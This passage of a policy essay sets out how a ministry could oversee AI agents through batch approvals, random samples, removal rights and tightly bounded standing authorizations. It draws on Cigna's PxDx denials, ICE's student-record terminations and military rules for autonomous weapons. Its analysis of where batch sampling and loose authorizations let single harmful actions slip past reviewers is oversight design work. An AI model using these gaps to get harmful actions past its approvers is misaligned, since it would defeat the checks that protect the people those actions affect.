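Cigna first called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that a refusal never denied anyone care because the review came after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a federal court in California, Cigna said that its medical directors saw the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and signed only if they agreed. It also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that patients received reasons for refusals and could appeal. In another filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

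Part of this defense is reasonable. If a policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor can confirm the mismatch quickly, and reading the patient's file wouldn't change the answer. But other claims look alike by their codes and depend on facts that the codes leave out, so reading the file can change the answer. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed the deficiency the patient's doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

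Patients could appeal the refusals, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. ProPublica later reported a House committee's figure that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans won about 80% of their appeals over a different kind of refusal. Even at that success rate, 96% of PxDx refusals would stand, whether or not they were correct. A ministry that relies on complaints to find its mistakes would likewise miss most of them.

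### What courts and states have done about it

Patients sued, and in March 2025 the judge let part of their case continue. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its directors did decide, because they signed. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, cannot be overseeing the algorithm.

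The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and nobody has yet proved them. He also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits. Three of the six original plaintiffs lost their remaining claims because Cigna's undisputed evidence indicated that PxDx had never handled their cases. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

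State legislatures have moved faster. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2025, that lets only a qualified doctor or other health professional make the final decision on medical necessity. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025, and seven more states followed in 2026, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a summary by the industry body RISE.

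Several of these laws, including Nebraska's and Iowa's, forbid an insurer to use AI as the *sole* basis for a refusal. An insurer using PxDx can still argue that the doctor's click is a second basis. Arizona's wording deals with batch signing better. Its *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, requires the medical director to "individually review" each refusal, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. But the law sets no minimum time, so an insurer could still claim that a few seconds is an individual review.

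Most of these laws restrict refusals but let insurers approve claims automatically. The ministry could similarly use larger batches for granting permits than for decisions that take something away. Some grants are favors, such as a payment to a minister's friend, so the ministry would need to exclude those from the larger batches.

### Three government batches

Three recent US cases show how the four conditions work on government decisions.

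| Batch | Alike? | Same facts? | Reversible? | Can one approver remove an item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign students' records, 2025 | No | No | Partly | No sign of it |
| Clemency by category, 2025 | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Senate nominees, since September 2025 | No | No | Only by the president, for most posts | No |

### The students' records

In spring 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) terminated thousands of foreign students' records in SEVIS, the government database that tracks them. Andre Watson, a senior official, explained the process to a judge that April (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025).

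His staff ran almost 1.3 million students through a national police database, which also includes missing persons and people who were never charged. They got more than 16,000 matches and eventually sent over 6,400 names to the State Department. One list of 735 names went out just before 5 p.m. on April 1. The State Department replied the next afternoon, offering to revoke the valid visas on the list and asking for the other students' records to be terminated. Fifteen minutes later, as the judge described it and Watson agreed, an official in Watson's division ordered the records of everyone on the list terminated. If that official spent the whole 15 minutes reading names, each student got 1.2 seconds, the same amount of time as each Cigna claim.

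The government said this was the end of a longer review. Watson testified that 10 to 20 employees, with help from contractors, had worked for two to three weeks and sorted the matches by charge and outcome. The government's lawyer added that a terminated record was only a "red flag" for schools and agencies to follow up, and that the students remained in the country lawfully. A later check found 23 false matches, which the government corrected.

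The reviewers appear to have checked the wrong thing. Judge Jeffrey White, quoted by Reason, found that the only individual assessment was whether the two databases named the same person. The reviewers needed to check whether the student had done anything that ends student status, such as being convicted of a serious violent crime. The amount of work doesn't seem to have been the problem, since ten people working six hours a day for two weeks could have given each of the 16,000 matches about two minutes.

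One student's entry showed a misdemeanor shoplifting charge marked "DISMISSED." In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in its *Memorandum Opinion* that ICE's termination of her record was arbitrary and capricious. Judge White had already issued a nationwide injunction in May 2025, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025).

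Two departments handled the list, but each could assume that the other had judged the individual cases. Watson's email left the State Department to take whatever action it thought appropriate, and the State Department passed most of the question back. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* says it remains unclear whether either department's review spared anyone. A batch form should therefore state which question each approver is answering.

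The terminations were also only partly reversible. ICE restored the records after courts intervened, but the State Department had revoked about 3,000 visas and apparently didn't restore them. A student whose visa was revoked would need a new one to return from a trip home. Before treating an action as reversible, the ministry should check whether another agency will act on it in the meantime.

### Clemency by category

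On January 17, 2025, three days before leaving office, President Joe Biden shortened the sentences of nearly 2,500 prisoners. The White House described them as people serving long sentences for nonviolent drug offenses who would receive shorter terms if sentenced today. An autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, signed clemency documents in the final weeks of his presidency.

Biden later told The New York Times that he "made every single" clemency decision. The Times also reported that he had approved categories of people rather than each name, according to *‘Executive Action Without the President’s Approval’* (Lucas 2025). Republicans on the House Oversight Committee concluded that aides had exercised the president's powers without his direct authorization, and called the resulting actions invalid (*Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* 2025). *Republicans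 unveil report advancing contested claims suggesting White House officials enacted policies* (Brown and Cappelletti 2025) says the committee's report largely repeats public information. Fox News quotes a defense of the process, according to which internal emails show a full procedure for supporting the president's decisions and checks on the autopen.

A Justice Department opinion from the George W. Bush years allows a president to delegate the signature but not the decision to sign, according to The Wall Street Journal's *GOP-Led House Panel Urges DOJ to Probe Biden's Executive Actions*. So the dispute is less about the autopen than about whether choosing a category of cases counts as deciding each one.

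In 1977, President Jimmy Carter pardoned Vietnam draft evaders as a group, without listing their names. Anyone could read the description and tell who was covered, and Carter's reason applied equally to all of them. A category based on outdated prison sentences comes close to this, because staff can compare the old sentence with the current one. But whether a prisoner would be dangerous after release depends on the individual, and staff can't determine that from the length of the sentence.

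That makes it important for someone to be able to remove a name. Fox News reports that a Justice Department ethics lawyer, Bradley Weinsheimer, complained the next day of "repeated requests and warnings". If the department's lawyers had been able to set aside doubtful names for the president to decide separately, the rest could have gone ahead the same day. Time was short, but a prisoner wrongly left out could have applied again, while nobody can take back a commutation after it has freed a dangerous prisoner. Waiting is still harmful to those left out, because they stay in prison and the next president may be less generous.

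### Senate nominees in groups

In September 2025, the Republican majority in the US Senate changed the chamber's practice so that one vote could confirm many nominees. The change covers lower-ranking executive posts and ambassadors, but not cabinet secretaries or federal judges. On September 18, the Senate confirmed 48 nominees by 51 votes to 47. It confirmed 107 more by the same margin in October.

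Republicans said that Democrats had left them little choice. Democrats were forcing separate votes on nearly every nominee, which used up weeks of Senate time on posts that earlier Senates had often filled without a recorded vote. Democrats answered that the nominees were unusually bad and deserved the scrutiny.

The groups do badly on the first two conditions, because one person's fitness to be an ambassador is no evidence of another's fitness to regulate car safety. Senate committees had already considered the nominees, though, and most would probably have won separate party-line votes. Batching matters for a nominee who would have lost one. In September, three Republicans could have defeated any one nominee by switching sides, but only by rejecting the other 47 as well.

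The Senate often confirmed groups of nominees by unanimous consent, and any senator used to have the right to remove a name from the list by objecting. In 2025 Democrats objected to almost every nominee, and the majority found a way around the objections. Whichever party was more at fault, a removal right is unlikely to last if it blocks everything.

The ministry can guard against this delay by requiring that each removed item get its own decision within a few days. If one approver keeps removing the same kind of item, the quorum should decide whether that kind belongs in batches. People waiting for a benefit also need protection, so a residence permit should stay valid while the approvers consider a renewal that one of them has removed.

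### What a sample can find

Approvers who can't read a whole batch may read a random sample of it. If a batch has N items and an approver checks n of them, the chance of missing all k harmful items is approximately (1 − n/N)<sup>k</sup>. For a batch of 1,000, this gives the following chances of finding at least one:

| Harmful items | Checking 50 | Checking 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
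| 50 | 93% | Almost 100% |

Checking 50 items in a batch of 1,000 will probably reveal a problem that affects 5% of them, but it will miss a single harmful item, such as an action against one critic's passport, 95% of the time. Even checking half the batch leaves a 50% chance of missing it. These figures assume that approvers recognize a harmful item when they see it. If they do so only half the time, the chance of catching it by checking 50 items falls from 5% to 2.5%.

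Sampling therefore measures error rates, which helps the ministry decide whether its agents are renewing permits correctly. It doesn't protect against a single decisive act, because a minister who wants to silence a particular critic needs only one item to get through. Even if a reviewer checks 50 items out of 1,000 and finds no problems, the batch could still plausibly contain more than 50 harmful items.

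Checking a sample also reveals only the kind of error the checker looks for. If the 23 false matches were all among the roughly 6,400 students on ICE's lists, about 0.4% of the identities were wrong. An auditor who checked 50 identities would have had an 84% chance of finding no error, and might have called the lists excellent. The auditor would have reached a very different result by checking whether each police record justified ending the student's stay.

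### A batch form for the ministry

Suppose that the ministry's agents propose to cancel 253 expired passports. A computer can compare all 253 expiry dates with today's date, so people don't need to spend time on that. What they need to worry about is a false date. Someone in the minister's office could change the expiry date on a critic's valid passport and wait for the agents to cancel it with the rest. The system therefore takes out any passport whose expiry date has changed in the past year. It finds three, sends them for separate approval, and presents the other 250 on this form:

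| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Cancel 250 passports |
| Single reason | Each passport expired before June 1 |
| Question for approvers | Is each passport really expired, and does anything suggest that someone chose these people for another reason? |
| Checked for every item | Expiry date, and whether anyone has changed it in the past year |
| Taken out automatically | Three passports with changed dates |
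| Unusual items, shown first | Two holders who are abroad, and one who is also the subject of a police data request |
| If an item is wrong | The holder may be unable to travel; the ministry can restore the passport within a day |
| Who chose the items | The renewals agent, from the full register; no official added or removed a name |
| Sample | 20 items for each approver, drawn at random after the list is final, with no overlap |
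| Removal | Any approver may remove any item without giving a reason |
| Decision | Each approver records a verdict before seeing the others' |
| Deadline | The batch lapses after five working days without two signatures |

The form fits the time approvers have. If an approver spends two hours a day on eight batches of 250 actions, each batch gets 15 minutes. Checking 20 sampled items takes 11 of those minutes at 33 seconds each, the time volunteers took when they saw an action's combined effect. The other four minutes are for the form itself and the unusual items. The ministry can therefore handle 2,000 actions a day in batches.

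Because the three samples don't overlap, the approvers together read 60 of the 250 items. A single harmful item has a 24% chance of being in one of the samples, compared with 8% if all three approvers read the same 20. This helps only because of the removal right, without which the two approvers who hadn't seen the problem could outvote the one who had.

If an approver only has doubts about an item, they can remove it and let the other 249 go ahead. But if a sampled passport has not expired, the reason given for the whole batch is false. One such passport in a sample of 60 suggests about four among the 250, so the approvers should send the entire list back.

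## Writing a standing authorization

Approvers can look at some of the items in a batch before signing it, but they can judge a standing authorization only by its wording. Armed forces have long written such permissions because soldiers under fire can't wait for approval. The ministry can borrow a good deal from their *rules of engagement*, the orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use weapons without asking again.

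### How rules of engagement work

The United States has a permanent set of rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005). The secretary of defense approves them, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's highest-ranking officer, issues them. Much of the text is secret, but the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for military lawyers, explains how the rules work.

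The rules separate self-defense from force used to carry out a mission. A unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against an attack or a demonstrated threat of imminent attack. The force should be enough to respond to the threat decisively, but should not exceed what that requires in nature, duration or scope.

By default, commanders on a mission may use any available weapon or tactic, and reasonable force, without getting permission first. Orders called *supplemental measures* change this default. Some operations, tactics and weapons require permission from the president, the secretary of defense or a combatant commander, who usually runs US forces in a whole region. Lower commanders can also issue supplemental measures, but only restrictive ones. If they tighten rules that the secretary has approved, they must notify the secretary.

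The ministry should copy this asymmetry. Any head of office could tell the agents to do less than an authorization allows, but only the quorum could let them do more. The ministry should also copy the duty to notify, because a minister could hold up payments to the election commission just by telling the agents to be careful. But it should reverse the default and forbid its agents from doing anything an authorization doesn't mention. A fighting force's rules mostly permit what they don't mention, because they can't list everything the force may need to do.

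The broadest permission in the US rules comes from declaring a force hostile, which only certain authorities may do. US units may then attack its members even if they have done nothing threatening, unless they are surrendering or too sick or wounded to fight. The *Operational Law Handbook* describes this as a shift in the basis for an attack "from conduct to status". A ministry can make the same shift without noticing if its authorization covers "anyone connected with a smuggling gang" rather than "anyone who presents a forged passport". A record can confirm that someone presented a forged passport, but somebody has to decide who is connected with a gang.

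Commanders can request further supplemental measures as an operation develops. The rules may change so often in the first days that military lawyers have to keep checking messages for updates. Tobias Vestner writes in *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024) that the rules usually come with a letter specifying which level of command may change which limit. Soldiers often carry a simplified version on a card, which can go out of date. An AI agent's authorization can too, so the agent should stop if it can't confirm that its version is current.

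Rules of engagement are a poor model in one respect. They help a leader control soldiers but do little to limit the leader's own power, because all the authority in them comes from the president and nobody outside the chain of command has to agree to them. The ministry can use the same form, but its quorum has to approve the text.

### The limits to state

A standing authorization should name who may act. If it permits "the ministry" to do something, it covers every official and agent there, including an agent the minister's office sets up tomorrow. It should also name a person who is accountable for the results.

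The description of *what they may act against* is the hardest part to write. A list of names leaves no room for interpretation, and a description that can be checked against a record leaves little. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, suggests that autonomous weapons could search for enemy command posts by looking for tents with heavy radio emissions, but a field hospital might also fit that description. If the authorization doesn't describe targets at all, whoever uses it chooses them.

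Limits on *where* and *for how long* depend on each other. One US artillery shell that Deveraux describes released two small munitions, which scanned a circle about 150 meters across for armored vehicles. The circle covered less than two hectares, so the officer who fired the shell could know roughly what was there. The Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew toward a ship beyond the horizon and then searched the area that the ship could have reached in the meantime. When a target can move freely, doubling the time quadruples that area. A ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere in about 700 square nautical miles after half an hour, and in 2,800 after an hour.

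The Pentagon tested another searching weapon successfully but never fielded it. According to a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lengthened.

For the ministry, "where" means which databases, offices and borders. If an authorization to block passports leaves this out, it might let an agent send the names to other countries, which may not delete them when the block ends. "How long" applies to both the authorization and each action under it. An authorization with no time limit lasts until somebody withdraws it. The US standing rules have no expiry date and were still current 15 years later, when the handbook came out. By contrast, the Department of War (2026) set a memorandum on how to discuss casualties in public to expire after one year.

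People can easily forget to limit *how many times* an AI may act when they have already set a time limit. At the ministry's volume, a one-day permission with no such limit could cover 10,000 actions.

An authorization should cap both the *cost* of each action and the total. With only a $500 cap on each payment, the agents could make 10,000 payments in a day and spend $5 million, while with only a $5 million cap on the total, they could pay all of it to the minister's friend. Where the harm isn't financial, the ministry can count something else, such as the number of days people can't travel. A military authorization could cap the civilian harm that commanders expect from each strike and from all strikes together.

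An authorization also needs to state which events end it, besides its expiry date. Otherwise it may stay in force after the reason for it is gone or the agent has changed. In the Lieber Institute article, Vestner suggests that the rules could specify when an algorithm that develops new features needs a new legal review. The ministry could suspend an authorization when it replaces the model behind an agent, when a court rules against one of the actions, or when errors exceed a set number.

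Finally, it should state *who must be told*. Approvers can't notice that officials are using the permission for something new if they hear nothing about it. Without notice, the person affected may find out about a blocked passport at the airport and have no time to appeal.

### Limits for autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator.

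In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) notes that the directive's area limit was new, as the 2012 version limited only time. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander who intends to search a whole province for a month could comply. Deveraux complains that the directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times and never defines what a commander must do before using such a weapon.

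The directive does require a quorum to approve weapons, but not to approve attacks. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must agree before developers begin formal work on most autonomous weapons, and a similar group of three must agree before forces receive them. A weapon needs approval again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, or if the enemy's expected countermeasures do. This is a good safeguard against stretching the original approval, although these officials all serve under the same president.

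The 2023 limits on time and area may not last. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still arguing in late July over what the update should contain. Anyone relying on the limits should check whether a newer text has replaced them.

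On June 8, 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which would add to the directive and turn much of it into law, making it harder to rewrite. Each weapon would need a "designated set of potential targets" as well as a time and an area. It would also have to keep records detailed enough to review an attack afterward.

International talks have addressed similar questions. A group of government experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. According to Deveraux's summary of its 2023 report, the group wanted states to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

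| Limit | Directive 3000.09 | HALO Act | 2023 expert report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Trained operators | A designated commander and trained operators | Trained operators |
| Targets | New approval if they change substantially | A designated set | Limited types |
| Place | As the commander and operator intend | A designated area | Limited |
| Duration | As the commander and operator intend | A designated time | Limited |
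| Number of attacks or total harm | No figure in its policy section | No figure in its section on limits | Limited scale |

Only the expert report has anything like a cumulative cap, and its term, "scale", is vague. Because neither US text has such a cap, a commander could respect the limits on time and place in either one and still approve a very large number of attacks at once.

Since 2024 the experts have been negotiating a draft text. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the March 2026 session, though some preferred "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argued that no single threshold suits every weapon, since a system that shoots down drones may need less live human input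 than one that hunts for targets in a city. That is reasonable, but it's an argument for setting different limits for different weapons, and neither phrase would give an approver a number to write down.

### One formation or a whole class of targets

The HALO Act defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes and types of targets, such as one model of tank. The bill uses this distinction to classify weapons. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that a person has already selected, but autonomous if it can pick any tank of a certain model.

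This distinction is useful for the ministry too. Someone who selects a tank formation has at least seen evidence that those tanks exist and where they are, but someone who selects a model of tank has approved attacks on tanks that may turn up next week beside a school. Similarly, "the 14 people named in this court order" is a specific group, while "people under court orders" is a class.

But the bill doesn't apply the distinction consistently. It requires a designated commander to be accountable for each "engagement or class of engagements". This is sensible for accountability, which is about who answers for an attack afterward, because having one named officer for all drone interceptions at a base is better than having nobody. However, the same commander must also "exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". If a commander can do that once for a whole class,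 a single decision could cover hundreds of attacks. The bill doesn't define a class of engagements, so one could be as narrow as a single night's defense of a bridge or as broad as every strike in a war.

Two other clauses leave gaps. One bars a drone that has lost contact with its operator from attacking targets an operator hasn't already selected. But it lists "general classes" among the possible selections, so a drone out of contact could perhaps keep attacking a whole class. The other requires "independent review" before a weapon attacks a new kind of target or covers a much larger area, but the reviewer is the designated commander, who may be the person who wants the wider targets. An approval system meant to check a single leader needs a second person to sign off on these changes.

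### Why anyone would decide in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) argues that live control fails in three situations. Some systems, such as missile defenses, act too fast for people to follow. Others, such as a submarine drone crossing an ocean, do so little for so long that nobody stays attentive. A swarm may have too many parts for one person to watch. In each case, Devitt thinks a commander can exercise better judgment beforehand, with time and expert advice.

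Devitt proposes an *advance control directive* for machines, modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. The machine's directive would describe the system, the conditions it needs, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and what records the machine must keep. Commanders would prepare by working through simulations, with fast systems slowed down and slow ones sped up. Devitt doesn't endorse any particular autonomous weapon, but argues that if one is ever justified, it should have such a directive.

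The medical comparison helps most in showing what makes a signature valid. A patient's directive carries more legal weight after repeated, well-informed conversations than after a single one, and misleading information can undermine it. Devitt applies this to commanders, who can't take moral responsibility if someone gave them partial information to serve an agenda. The ministry's approvers are in the same position if the minister's staff both draft the authorization and choose the examples. One remedy is to test the draft on last year's records before anyone signs, so that the approvers can read the names of the people it would have affected and ask whether they meant to include them.

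Deveraux has a more practical worry, which is that forces will soon have autonomous weapons without clear rules for using them. A person is always in control in some sense, on this view, because people design a weapon, give it a mission and decide when to launch it. Policy should therefore define what they must do before the launch. Deveraux groups the requirements under four headings:

- *Certification*: the people who plan and launch the weapon have trained on it.
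- *Authority*: the rules specify which rank can release which weapon. A division might control weapons that go deep into enemy territory, while a battalion could release less controversial ones.
- *Restrictions*: planners work through a checklist that includes flight paths, attack areas, and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
- *Accountability*: the force investigates attacks that go wrong and shares the findings, perhaps in a database like the one for aviation accidents.

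Deveraux warns that keeping the authority to release these weapons at too high a level would make them useless in ordinary combat. The HALO Act, by contrast, designates the highest-ranking officer in command of the weapon. A very senior officer is easy to hold responsible but may know little about a particular attack. The ministry must also choose how senior the official should be, and it can let a local official use an authorization as long as that official can't change it.

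Training and checklists make good decisions more likely, but they don't limit how much one decision covers. Deveraux would treat proper planning by trained staff as sufficient human judgment. That view could be right for a launch against one headquarters but much less convincing for a month of launches.

Rules of engagement could include all these limits without a new kind of document. In the Lieber Institute article, Vestner argues that they already combine political, military and legal aims, and that commanders can adapt them to each mission. They could set the zones and tasks for which operators may use an AI system, require time checks, and oblige operators to refer surprises to a superior. *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that legal, military and technical experts at a workshop in The Hague were less sure that ordinary rules would be enough. They thought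 AI was so complex and unpredictable that it might need separate directives for particular contexts.

### Consent to what nobody foresaw

One objection is that nobody can consent in advance to circumstances they haven't imagined. Devitt concedes that the medical evidence supports this. Many studies have found that advance care directives make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover enough of what might happen. War is just as hard to predict. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

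Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions whose results they can accept, and that the machine will keep behaving the same way. This is fairly convincing for a robot that searches a collapsed mine, but less so for a long-running authorization, where the machine may behave exactly as before while its circumstances change.

A better reply is that unforeseen cases can go back to a person. The directive and the HALO Act both require a weapon to stop if it can't stay within its limits. Deveraux points out that this is a burden when an enemy jams communications, because the weapon must then return or destroy itself. The ministry's agents almost never lose contact, so it can adopt the rule with little difficulty.

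But the rule works only if the agent detects that something is new. An agent that blocks the passports of people under court travel bans won't detect that the government has replaced the judges. The simplest limits, such as an expiry date or a maximum number, may therefore be the most valuable, because they take effect even when nobody has realized that the situation has changed.

A commander could also be said to accept responsibility for every outcome without consenting to each one. People do this whenever they delegate, and it settles who answers for a mistake, but it doesn't help the person whose passport the ministry wrongly blocks. Patients sign advance directives about their own bodies, and the earliest ones let them refuse treatment, whereas the approvers would be authorizing actions that affect other people. They should therefore use advance authority only where they could defend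 the result to someone harmed by it and where the ministry can correct a mistake.

### Emergencies

Emergencies are the strongest reason to grant authority in advance, but also the easiest to abuse. An emergency power should be defensive and narrow, end quickly, and be followed by a prompt review.

Directive 3000.09 exempts an autonomous weapon from the senior review if an operator supervises it, it attacks only equipment, not people, and it defends a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against an attack that is urgent or might overwhelm the defenders. The ministry's equivalent of this exemption is the one-day block on a stolen passport.

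Such exceptions tend to widen. As Scharre explains, the 2012 version required people to be beside the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand, and the 2023 version dropped that requirement. The 2023 version also added an exception for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, without requiring the attack to be urgent or overwhelming. Each change may have had a good military reason, but fewer actions reach the approvers when an exception widens, so the quorum should approve any change to an emergency clause.

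The trigger should be a fact that someone can check later. The US rules of engagement let anyone at any level judge that a threat is imminent, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. That standard makes sense for a soldier who may have only seconds to act, but it's too loose for a ministry. A trigger such as "a threat to public order" would be worse, because the minister could declare one whenever a critic planned a trip.

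The expiry time should match how long it takes to reach the approvers. If two of them can always meet within 24 hours, an emergency block doesn't need to last a week. It should lapse unless the approvers extend it. No official should be able to renew it, because repeated renewals could keep a one-day block in place all year.

The quorum should then review every use on the next working day, even if the block has already lapsed. Otherwise an official could stop a journalist from catching a particular flight and never have to explain it. A refusal at this stage should have consequences, such as suspending the official's emergency power.

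A limit on the number of emergency actions works for the ministry because, when it reaches the limit, someone only has to telephone the approvers. Such a limit might not work for a warship. If 30 missiles are approaching and the rules allow 20 interceptions, the crew may die. The ship is better off with strict limits on place, time and type of target.

### Rewriting a loose authorization

Suppose the minister's staff bring the approvers this draft:

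> To protect public safety, the ministry may take all necessary measures to stop persons involved in smuggling, and those who assist them, from leaving the country. Officials will use this power responsibly and will keep the approvers informed as appropriate.

It sounds moderate, and an approver in a hurry might well sign it. Approvers can test it by asking what each part permits and what it leaves out.

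| Draft | What it permits | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| "The ministry" | Action by any official or agent | Only the border agent may act, in the version that the approvers have tested. The head of border control answers for it. |
| "All necessary measures" | Cancelling passports, watch lists, detention | The agent may block a passport temporarily and do nothing else. |
| "Persons involved in smuggling, and those who assist them" | Action against a gang's landlord, its lawyer, or a journalist who interviewed a member | The holder must be under a current court travel ban in a smuggling case. The passport number must match the court's order. |
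| "From leaving the country" | Asking other governments to stop the person | The block applies only at the country's own exits. The agent may not pass the name to anyone else. |
| No duration | A permanent power and permanent blocks | The authorization lapses after 90 days. A block ends with the court's ban or after 14 days, whichever comes first. |
| No number | Thousands of blocks a day | The limit is ten new blocks a day and 250 in total. |
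| No limit on cost | Repeated blocks on one person | Nobody may lose more than 14 days a year under this authorization, and everyone together no more than 3,000. |
| "Responsibly" | Continued use after mistakes | Two wrongful blocks, a contrary court ruling or a new version of the agent suspends the authorization. Any one approver may also suspend it. |
| "Informed as appropriate" | Telling nobody | The holder learns of the block at once, with the reason and how to appeal. The approvers get every name and the running totals each week. |

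These numbers are based on the assumption that courts issue about 200 of these bans in 90 days. A limit of 250 leaves some room for a busy month, while a limit of 5,000 would be too high to stop anything. If a court's ban lasts longer than 14 days, the ministry can ask the quorum to extend the block. Extensions would add about three cases per working day, which the approvers could handle as a batch because a judge has already decided each one.

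A single approver who suspends the authorization can slow the ministry down but can't stop it from enforcing court orders, because new cases then go to the quorum one at a time. The agent's software should enforce the limits on number and time, because the agent may misread them if it has to apply them itself.

The rewritten version has a cost. A smuggler with a ticket for tonight and no travel ban could leave, so the approvers might add an emergency clause:

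> A duty officer may block a passport for 24 hours if the police confirm in writing that they have asked a court in a smuggling case to ban the holder from travel. The officer may not block the same person twice in a year or more than five people in a day. The officer must tell the holder at once, and the quorum will review each block on the next working day.

Some smugglers will still get away, because the police haven't yet gathered enough evidence to go to court. Under the original draft, the ministry would have stopped some of them, but it could also have stopped the landlord, the lawyer and the journalist, none of whom is under a travel ban.

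A minister could still look for a friendly judge to issue bans against critics by labeling the critics smugglers. The agent would enforce those bans because they fit the authorization's wording exactly. But the minister would need the judge's help as well as the agent's, the critics would know about the blocks immediately, and their names would appear on the approvers' list that week. Any one of the three approvers could then suspend the authorization.

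## What happened when armed forces widened standing authority

Governments have sometimes broadened their armed forces' standing authority and sometimes withdrawn it, which provides some evidence of the effects. This evidence needs careful interpretation because leaders tend to widen authority when fighting gets worse, and worse fighting kills more people under any rules.

### Eisenhower's advance permission to use nuclear weapons

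In the 1950s, US planners feared that a Soviet attack on Washington might kill the president before anyone could order a response. President Dwight Eisenhower therefore gave a few senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. The first permission, in 1956, covered defense against bombers. By late 1959 he had approved broader instructions for the commanders of US forces in the Atlantic and Europe and of the Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force.

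*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains the text of the instructions, which have many of the limits a standing authorization needs. Only a few top commanders could use the authority. The instructions listed the attacks that could justify a nuclear response, such as a major assault on large US forces abroad, to keep a border skirmish from starting a nuclear war. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower kept tightening the drafts. He objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted a senior defense official to make sure the commanders all understood the text the same way.

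For most attacks on US forces abroad, the wording still did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet-led armies had overrun US troops in West Germany with tanks, the commander in Europe could have answered with nuclear weapons. This may have been deliberate, since Burr notes that it fitted Eisenhower's ideas about deterrence.

The instructions also outlived Eisenhower's presidency. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), McGeorge Bundy, an aide to President John F. Kennedy, warned him in writing in January 1961 that the instructions meant a subordinate facing a large Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy let the instructions stand, and they remained in force during the Cuban missile crisis.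 In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. But a year later he recommended an updated version, and President Lyndon Johnson approved it with little change. Similar arrangements seem to have lasted until at least the late 1980s.

An expiry date would have made each new president decide whether to grant the authority, instead of whether to change or revoke it. No commander ever used the authority, which is reassuring but doesn't prove it was safe. Even if the risk of a disastrous mistake had been 5% a year, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of going 30 years without one.

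### Three changes to the US strike rules

The United States has changed its rules for drone strikes and commando raids outside conventional war zones three times since 2013. The rules were strict at first. In 2011 and 2012, seven decision-makers, including the president, had to approve a strike in Yemen or Somalia, and any one of them could block it, according to a leaked study cited in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

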